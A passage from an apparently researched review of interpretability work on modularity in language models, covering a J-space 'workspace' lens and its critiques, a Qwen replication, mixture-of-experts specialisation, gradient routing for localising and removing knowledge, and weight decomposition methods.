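A random direction has a gain of about 1 by definition. The lens vectors also had a gain near 1 in the early layers, but their gain rose to roughly 10 in the workspace layers and fell again near the end. The gain of the directions in which single neurons of the previous layer write stayed close to 1 throughout. An arbitrary choice of coordinates would lack the lens vectors' high gain, which comes from the weights alone and does not depend on the choice of prompts.

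A large response could come from only a few neurons, but the researchers report a separate analysis that found broader as well as stronger connections to neurons. This supports the idea of broadcasting, though it is evidence against structural modularity because many components share the same directions.

Butlin and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The lens selects directions that influence the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model. They could be influential for many unrelated reasons and still pass the test.

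A simple example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the stream has 100 dimensions, and the later layers multiply the first coordinate by 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged. A random vector of length one grows by a factor of about 1.4. An output direction u with 0.1 in every entry favours no coordinate, but its lens vector is uJ = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). Rescaled to length one, this is about (0.71, 0.07, …, 0.07), and the later layers stretch it by a factor of 7.1. That is five times the figure for a random vector, because multiplying u by J has already enlarged the coordinate that the later layers amplify.

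In a real model, J summarises many layers and the gain concerns only the next MLP, so we can't tell how much of the tenfold figure comes from this. A suitable baseline would be to multiply random output directions by J instead of word directions. If the resulting vectors also had a gain near 10, we could conclude little about words or workspaces from the result.

Sparse autoencoder features provide a partial answer, because the autoencoder doesn't select them for their influence on the output. Gurnee and colleagues sorted these features by how sharply their lens readings concentrate on a few tokens. Sharpness depends on the shape of a reading, not its size, so this sorting doesn't directly favour influential features. The sharpest 1 per cent had the highest gain, while the bottom half had a gain near 1. In the early workspace layers, the sharpest features had a higher gain than the lens vectors.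 The researchers conclude that the lens only partly captures whatever the model uses as a workspace.

### Attention heads that carry lens vectors

An attention head reads vectors from earlier positions, multiplies them by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The matrix determines which directions the head can carry. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head in two ways:

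- Gain is the average length of the output for a set of directions, compared with random ones.
- Label preservation is a measure of whether each direction comes out as itself. If the "spider" vector goes in, and the output resembles "spider" more than any other lens vector, the score is 1. If "spider" comes second, the score is 1/2, and so on. The researchers averaged this over the set and subtracted the equivalent score for random directions, so a head that copies everything scores zero.

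They ranked the heads on both scores, kept the worse of each head's two ranks, and selected the best 1 per cent in the workspace layers, which they call the broadcast heads. For comparison, they repeated the selection for each of several other sets of directions, including neuron outputs, several groups of autoencoder features, and the lens vectors after a random rotation. The heads selected for the original lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for any other set.

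The rotated vectors are a good control because they have the same lengths and the same angles between them as the originals. If some heads carry the original vectors much better than any heads carry the rotated ones, the cause must be how the vectors line up with the weights. Splitting the activations alone can't provide this kind of evidence.

However, rotating the vectors also breaks their link with J, so the control can't be used to answer the objection about selection. The lens includes effects on later positions, which an activation can reach only through attention, so lens vectors should already tend to lie along directions that attention heads carry well. This could explain a high gain, but it less easily explains why each vector comes out most similar to itself. Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version of the lens that excludes effects on later positions. Selecting heads with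 that version would remove this source of bias.

They then zeroed the output of the broadcast heads and compared the effects with those of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measurement | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens readings retained, in the most affected middle layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
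| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | slightly above 0.54 |
| Drop in experiential language, relative to the drop after J-space ablation | about a third | almost none |

The most striking result comes from the injection test, in which the concept has to travel from the user's message to the model's reply. Removing the broadcast heads nearly eliminated the reports, which confirms that the scores calculated from the weights identify heads that matter for this task.

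The effect on the J-space as a whole is smaller. Two thirds of the top readings remained even in the worst-affected layers, so most of the content at a given position doesn't depend on these heads. Some of it probably comes from computation at the same position or from heads outside the top 1 per cent.

Random heads are also a rather weak comparison. Removing the broadcast heads changed more than twice as many next-token predictions as removing random heads did, so the two ablations didn't disturb the model equally. A better control would be the heads that best carry the other sets of directions, since they would also be selected for how well they carry something. If removing them damaged routine processing and spared the injected concepts, while removing the broadcast heads did the reverse, the two results would together be a double dissociation between components. The existing experiment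 provides at most the second result.

### Set, stream or workspace

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a workspace because of what it does, but they write that they provide no evidence of "clearly encapsulated modules" in the processing outside it. They show that whether a representation enters the J-space depends on the task, but they haven't identified what causes it to enter.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe the J-space as "a subframe, not a dedicated population of units". A subframe here is a selection from the larger, overcomplete set of directions that the model uses. Their own theory predicts that the brain has special workspace neurons, with long fibres that connect distant regions. The model has no such neurons, but they don't consider this a serious objection to comparing the J-space with the brain's workspace, because they think brains and computers could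 implement the same function differently. It does mean, however, that the J-space can't be treated as a group of neurons that one could remove.

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- In a privileged set, certain representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- In a privileged stream, those representations also form a unified whole, for instance because shared mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
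- In a full workspace, the stream also connects specialised modules, has a limited capacity, sends its contents to all the modules, and influences what enters next.

They think the evidence for a privileged set is strong, but such a set could still fail to be a stream. In their hypothetical example, some representations are available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. The two groups might hardly affect each other and might influence reasoning through different mechanisms. The lens would still find both, since both make certain words more likely.

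There are some signs that the J-space's contents form a stream. In multi-step arithmetic, earlier contents determine later ones, as we would expect if they formed a connected line of reasoning. The broadcast heads could be a shared mechanism, but Butlin and colleagues point out that the scores for these heads are averages. A head could score well by carrying part of the J-space accurately and ignoring the rest, or by carrying all of it imperfectly. They would find it more convincing if the same heads carried most of the J-space accurately, and they think researchers may well find such heads.

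Modules are the missing part of a full workspace. If a model is a mixture of circuits of varying size and independence, it isn't clear what sending information to every module would mean. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the word "workspace", but they think a reader could easily take it to mean more than the experiments show. They add that the traditional picture may be too tidy for the human brain as well.

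They also suggest that the J-space may only approximate the real structure, which they call the W-space. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog" and "DOG", and for the same word in other languages, but the model might use one concept for all of them. It might also have a concept for "sheepdog" that the lens can't identify.

This raises the question of when two lenses have found the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues propose a measure. For a candidate space F, let d_F(x) be the distance from an activation x to the nearest point in F. The difference between two candidates F and G is then

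Δ(F, G) = √(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))² over real activations).

Two candidates count as close if they approximate the model's activations equally well. This avoids depending on a particular list of directions, but it can also treat quite different spaces as the same. Suppose every activation lies on the diagonal, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). Let F contain only the positive first axis and G only the positive second axis. Each activation is equally far from both, so Δ is zero, even though F and G share only the origin. To show that two lenses have found the same workspace, we would also need to check that they pick out the same part of each activation and that intervening on that part has the same effects.

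### A replication in Qwen

In the third commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed independent test in any of the commentaries. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They averaged over 25 passages instead of 1,000, which should matter little because the original team got almost equally good results with ten.

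| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Bringing a concept to mind on request | Moderate success |
| Hidden steps in multilingual and misspelled prompts | Replicated |
| Implied associations | Low scores, which Nanda attributes to a strict test and counts as a success |
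| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The failures on rhyme and arithmetic matter because these were among the clearest cases of silent reasoning in Claude. Nanda thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. He also suspects that the two-step questions were too easy. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. If so, a successful swap doesn't show that the model reasoned in two steps. This explanation is less likely for Claude, where the middle step took effect at an earlier depth than the answer.

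The less distinct blocks in Qwen bear more directly on structure. If the middle layers contain several overlapping bands, the single workspace in Claude might be a feature of particular models, or of looking at only 25 layers. The replications that Nanda lists don't include the MLP gain or the broadcast heads. Those are the results that bear most on whether the J-space is a separate part, and a test of them on an open model would be particularly useful. (The community article on Gemma and the unsuccessful attempt on GPT-2 are mainly relevant to whether the lens gives meaningful readings at all.)

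Despite these mixed results, Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in what he calls a cognitive space or working memory. He argues that if a model works out an answer in several steps within one forward pass, it has to keep the intermediate results in the residual stream, because the stream is the only connection between layers.

Nanda also explains why a concept might have a consistent direction. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it looks up many facts at once, including basketball and Chicago, before it can determine which ones it will need. Many other names might lead to "basketball", and many later circuits might use it, so it's efficient to represent it with the same direction each time. He compares this to a shared interface in a computer program. If only one circuit uses another's output, the two could use a private direction instead.

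This explanation seems right to me as far as it goes, and it doesn't require the J-space to be a separate part. A shared interface is a convention about how to write a variable, and separate circuits can follow it without sharing a mechanism. On this account we should expect a privileged set, but we would need further evidence for a stream. Nanda finds many of the detailed claims about structure plausible but not fully convincing, and suspects that some may not hold in other models. He also regards the lens as only one way to reach the working memory, alongside autoencoders and probes.

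The most original finding from Nanda's team was that four Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's readings after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of poetry. When the team steered activations away from these tokens, the model recognised puns and rhymes less often. Nanda suggests that the tokens might be evidence of a subroutine for resolving ambiguity, which would be closer to a working part than to a stored variable. But steering at any single position didn't work, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect. Nanda acknowledges that the tokens could also be a sign of uncertainty that other processing produces.

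### Descriptions that go further than the experiments

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models*, a summary of the research for a general audience. It describes an experiment that involved "deleting the J-space entirely", after which Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

The ablation removed at most ten lens vectors at each position, while about 25 are typically active, so much of the J-space's content may have remained. It also isn't clear what deleting all of it would mean, since the lens vectors can together span the whole residual stream.

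The claim about lost functions is also too broad. Two-step reasoning nearly disappeared under the heaviest ablation. The model could still summarise and translate, but less well than a smaller model.

Anthropic's summary comes closer to a module claim when it describes the abilities that survive the ablation as "what the rest of the network handles on its own". This wording implies that the J-space is a part of the network that the researchers switched off. But the ablation removed directions from activations, and all the neurons and attention heads kept working. The same neurons may serve two-step reasoning when lens vectors are present and grammar when they're absent. The experiment shows which tasks depend on the deleted directions, but it doesn't identify the components that perform the surviving tasks.

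The second example comes from experts, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make. Dehaene and Naccache, who discussed the work with Anthropic in late May and early June 2026, write in their introduction that the original architecture does not separate encapsulated modules from a global workspace, but that such a distinction "appears with training". Gurnee and colleagues do not claim this. They show that some tasks can proceed without certain J-space contents, which a task can do without having its own module. For example, the model could continue a Spanish passage after the swap from Spanish to French, but nobody showed that the components that write Spanish are closed to other information. Later in the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe the J-space much more cautiously, as a subframe in shared units.

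### Experiments that could settle the question

The most useful next step would be to find out how information enters the J-space. The line-length experiment is a good place to start, because the count appeared in the lens only when a question required it. Researchers could patch activations from one condition into the other, one head or MLP at a time, to find the components that write the count into the J-space when it is needed.

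They could then do the same for other properties, such as the language of a passage or the tense of a sentence. If the same components control whether each property enters the J-space, the J-space has a shared gate, and calling it a stream would make sense. If each property enters by its own route, the J-space is more like a common vocabulary for separate circuits. Removing a shared gate should also leave the model unable to report any of these properties but still able to do the routine tasks that use them.

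The broadcast heads need a similar test. Researchers could report how well each head carries each lens vector, rather than averaging over all the vectors, and check whether the same heads carry vectors for animals, numbers, languages and plans. They could also repeat the injection experiment with concepts from many categories while removing one head at a time. If some heads mattered only for countries and others only for emotions, that would be evidence against a unified stream, even if the average scores stayed high.

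Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test based on how people and animals learn to connect two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", with a varying number of unrelated words between them. Preliminary results indicate that J-space ablation harms performance when there is a gap but not when the two words are adjacent. This could mean that only the task with a gap needs the J-space, but longer gaps may also make the task harder. To rule this out, researchers would need another ablation that harms the adjacent case more than the separated one.

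To show that the J-space is a structurally separate part of the model, researchers would have to compare the neurons and attention heads that handle its contents with those that handle the remainder. They could count shared components, as Han and colleagues did for neurons. Little overlap would support structural modularity. The broad connections found so far make little overlap seem unlikely for the neurons that read the J-space, but it's more plausible for the attention heads that carry its contents between positions.

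To look for modules outside the J-space, researchers could apply the patching test for encapsulation to a routine task such as breaking lines. They would identify the components that track line length, keep those components' normal inputs, and replace everything else, including the J-space, with values from unrelated text. If the components still computed the line length correctly, they would be encapsulated.

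## Networks whose parts are known in advance

A test for modules can miss modules that exist or report modules that don't. Suppose 10 out of 100 pairs of abilities have separate modules, and a test detects 9 of them but also gives a positive result for 18 of the other 90. Two thirds of its 27 positive results are then wrong. To measure how often each kind of error occurs, we need networks whose modules we already know, at least in part. Mixture-of-experts models have separate sets of weights by design. Gradient routing trains a chosen skill into chosen weights. Researchers who decompose weights instead of activations test their methods on toy networks with known mechanisms.

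### How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that MLP with many, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the activation h by a matrix to get one score per expert, and converts the scores into weights gᵢ. The layer then runs only the highest-scoring experts and outputs

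Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h),

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. The open model OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise the router tends to send almost everything to a few experts.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have separate weights, but this doesn't show that they have separate functions. They also aren't encapsulated, since they all read the same residual stream and share the attention layers. The router chooses experts using only a token's activation, so tokens with similar activations go to similar experts, whatever makes the activations similar. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that specialisation therefore results from how a model arranges its activations, and is at least as hard to interpret as that arrangement. In gpt-oss-20b,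 they found that the first layer sent the word "apple" to much the same experts whether the text was about everyday life or programming, while in later layers the experts increasingly differed.

### Subject, token or task

Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert's output was largest and asked it to describe the expert's role. A second model then used the description to predict which passages the expert was active in. For most experts, it scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

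They also sorted the vocabulary into groups and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 narrow groups than with 10 broad ones, which they take as evidence of narrow specialisation. But merging groups can only lower this measure, so finer groups will tend to give any expert a higher score.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that one expert typically handles many unrelated topics. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. An expert's features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. The features of an expert that covered one subject should all fall into one cluster, while random features would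 occupy about 16.6, so the experts were roughly a third of the way from chance to a single subject.

They suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. The penalty for uneven use may also contribute, because if a small training batch contains mostly medical text, the penalty pushes the router to spread that text over all the experts. Both results could be right if the passages that produce an expert's largest outputs show only one of its several functions.

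*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines neurons inside the experts. The researchers scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the stream, including the router's weight, and kept the top 6.25 per cent for each kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent.

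Neurons selected for only one kind of text were unevenly spread across experts. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of experts held more than their share of the neurons for a given kind of text, and together they held 66 to 83 per cent of those neurons. Yet these experts also contained neurons for other subjects. Task format mattered too, as multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject shared only about 35 per cent of their top neurons. These models therefore specialise by subject, but the divisions between subjects don't match the divisions between experts.

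### Removing experts

How often the router chooses an expert is a poor predictor of how much the expert matters. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed single experts in three models and measured the change in next-token loss. They compared the results with four statistics, including how often each expert was active and how large its activations were. None reliably predicted which of a token's active experts mattered most, in any of the five layers they tested in each model.

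One reason is redundancy, since an expert may seem useless when removed because others can stand in for it. In the early and middle layers tested in OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts from a single layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, which corresponds to an 8 per cent fall in the probability of the right token. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431.

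Other experts have no substitute. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with over a thousand experts in a layer, blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34 per cent, and blocking another lowered the probability of geographical words by 23 per cent. Blocking a random expert had no effect. For two other categories, blocking the matching expert did almost nothing, because the router rarely chose it.

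The most careful test of whether groups of experts are modules is *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* by Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026). They used Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. For each of three languages and three other kinds of text, they selected the 16 experts the router favoured most. They fixed these six families before removing any experts. To count as a module, a family had to meet two conditions. Removing it had to have a larger effect on its own kind of text than removing random experts did, and the largest side effect had to be at most a third of the intended effect.

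| Family removed | Increase in loss on its own text | Threshold from removing random experts | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | none given |

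Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these figures, but only Arabic still passes when the rule allows for statistical uncertainty. The result for mathematics also depends on the measure. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a general one, although the tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Removing the code family greatly increased the loss on programming problems but didn't change how many of them the model solved.

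Salomone and colleagues conclude that only one of the six families is a robust module, but their method may have missed others. Each family seems to consist of 16 expert numbers, and they removed the experts with those numbers from every layer. Renumbering the experts in any layer, along with the matching rows of the router, would not change the model's output, so expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next. The method could therefore easily miss a code module whose experts have different numbers in different layers. This problem weakens the five negative results more than the positive result for Arabic.

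Separate weights allow experts to specialise but don't ensure that they will. In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026), experts trained in the usual way handled a mixture of domains, while an extra training objective made each expert concentrate on a few of them.

### Training a skill into chosen weights

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) proposes masking these gradients depending on the data, so that text about a chosen subject changes only a chosen region of the network. We then know in advance where at least part of the related skill should be.

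Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In each layer they reserve one attention head and 64 MLP neurons for the target subject, and train as follows:

1. On text labelled as the target subject, run the whole network but set the gradients of all the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn.
2. On text confidently labelled as something else, set the reserved weights to zero while the network runs. The other weights learn to work without them.
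3. On unlabelled text, train normally.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

Cloud's version masked gradients as they passed back through the activations. This also disturbs the gradients of earlier weights, and it lets target text change some weights that it should not affect.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the unreserved weights learned only about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000. This is probably because the reserved weights were already handling Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too. Leakage into the unreserved weights fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

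They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, this model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without them. Its performance on other subjects fell as much as if it had been trained with about 5 per cent less compute. When retrained on biology, it needed 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary model. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training by a standard method needed only 50. This suggests that most of the biology was in the reserved weights.

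In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small MLP, or module, for each target subject next to the main MLP. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes trains the rest of the network. Their score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on stories, topics whose module was present scored 0.95 on average, and the main body of stories scored 0.94.

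With only the module for alien encounters on, the model still scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, since much of predicting them depends on knowing ordinary English. This is a useful benchmark for ablation tests, because removing a real module can leave most of a skill intact if the rest of the network has learned what that skill shares with others. The modules also show a double dissociation, since the model does well on each topic when that topic's module is on and badly when only another topic's module is on.

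The approach has scaled well so far. Roland and colleagues applied it to four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) in a model with 800 million parameters. They report that it still matches the effect of leaving the data on a subject out of training in models of up to 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, but trains only small added sets of weights and leaves the original model fixed.

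Localising what a network learns doesn't guarantee that we can remove it cleanly. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to confine memorised passages to certain neurons by masking gradients. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before those neurons were removed, and removing them harmed its general performance more the longer it had trained. The other weights had apparently come to rely on them. Shilov's second step, which trains the network to work without the reserved weights, should reduce this problem.

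### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Weights are more direct evidence of structural modularity than activations, because functions with separate directions in the stream can still share neurons. Decomposing the weights also avoids the rotation problem. If we rotate the stream, the directions that each piece of the weights reads from and writes to rotate with it, so removing that piece has the same effect as before.

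The pieces can be very simple. A matrix of the form uvᵀ measures how much of the direction v an activation contains and writes that amount along u. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of such pieces plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder.

A separate small network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. The training objective asks for four things:

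- The pieces should add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible should be necessary for any one token.
- Removing unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output nearly unchanged.
- Each piece should be necessary for as few tokens as possible, which discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs.

The third condition is the most demanding. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3, so the method must count both as necessary.

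Earlier versions checked this less strictly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, in which each component spans the weights of the whole network. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input and keeps only the top few. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a stochastic version and reports that it recovers known mechanisms in toy models better than its predecessor. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this version is more practical because it uses simple pieces and learns how necessary each one is. The stochastic version tests random combinations of removals, while the 2026 method also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

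The builders of a toy model know which mechanisms a decomposition method should find in it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition can find mechanisms that don't correspond to neurons, attention heads or layers, including mechanisms that work on features in superposition. In a transformer trained on an artificial copying task, the method identified the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence.

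They also describe a toy network in which it could fail. The network fits 64 mechanisms into layers of 21 neurons, in eight groups whose mechanisms share neurons. Only one mechanism is ever active at a time, and the sum of each group is itself a simple piece. Requiring few necessary pieces therefore does not favor a decomposition into 64 pieces over one into 8. The newer method includes the fourth condition for this reason.

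For language models, the results are promising but incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 are necessary for each token. With all the pieces, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When they kept only the pieces with a necessity above zero, the loss rose to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after 12 per cent of its training.

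The researchers searched for the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal would do the most damage. The removals found in 20 steps did moderate damage, but with those found in 160 steps, the model's predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones. The researchers argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, which is fair, since some combinations of removals may create behaviour that the network never shows. But there is no agreed point at which failure counts against the decomposition.

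In the attention layers, most pieces span several heads. This agrees with evidence from the mixture-of-experts models that a network's functions needn't match the units engineers build it from.

### Why a weight decomposition is also a choice

A matrix, like an activation, has many exact decompositions. For example, the matrix that leaves every two-dimensional activation unchanged is the sum of a piece that copies the first coordinate and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece that copies the diagonal component and a piece that copies the counter-diagonal component.

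If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first description needs one piece per input and the second needs two, so the method should select the first. If the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), it should select the second, although the weights are the same. The result therefore depends on both the weights and the text we run through the network. It also depends on what we count as simple, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their penalties are the best ones.

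The method also assumes a form of modularity, namely that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. The small number of pieces each token needs is still a finding, because a network could have needed most of them. But 10,000 small pieces aren't modules in the sense of a part for grammar or arithmetic. To show that such parts exist, researchers would have to group the pieces and find that different abilities need largely different groups. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a way to group them but rarely use it.

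### The missing error rates

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies activation-based tests to networks with known modules and reports how many of the modules the tests find and how many false alarms they give. Salomone and colleagues come closest, having run their procedure on a Qwen model that earlier researchers had described as having separate experts for languages and tasks. They found the same pattern. Two languages shared 60 per cent of their favoured experts by the Jaccard index, while a language and a task shared 19 per cent. This checks the routing overlaps but not the conclusions based on removing experts. They also acknowledge that they had no negative control, a network in which the test should find nothing.

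*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses an artificial network with 24 components whose roles are known. Six of them form three pairs in which either member can do the job alone, so removing just one has little effect. Someone who removed one component at a time would probably miss all six. However, the experiments concern a system that learns from damaging the network, not the accuracy of tests for modules.

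The models that Roland and colleagues trained would be well suited to a proper validation. Each layer adds up the outputs of its modules, so one could merge the modules into a single wide MLP and shuffle its neurons without changing the function. Researchers who didn't know the original arrangement could then try to recover it from neuron overlap or with learned rotations like those Saha and colleagues used. The hit rate would be the share of modules they recovered.

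A suitable negative control would be a model trained with two modules for the same subject, with each document randomly assigned to one of them. The two halves of the subject would have partly separate weights but require the same skill, so any test result indicating two different functions would be a false positive. An ordinary model would be unsuitable because it might have developed modules of its own.
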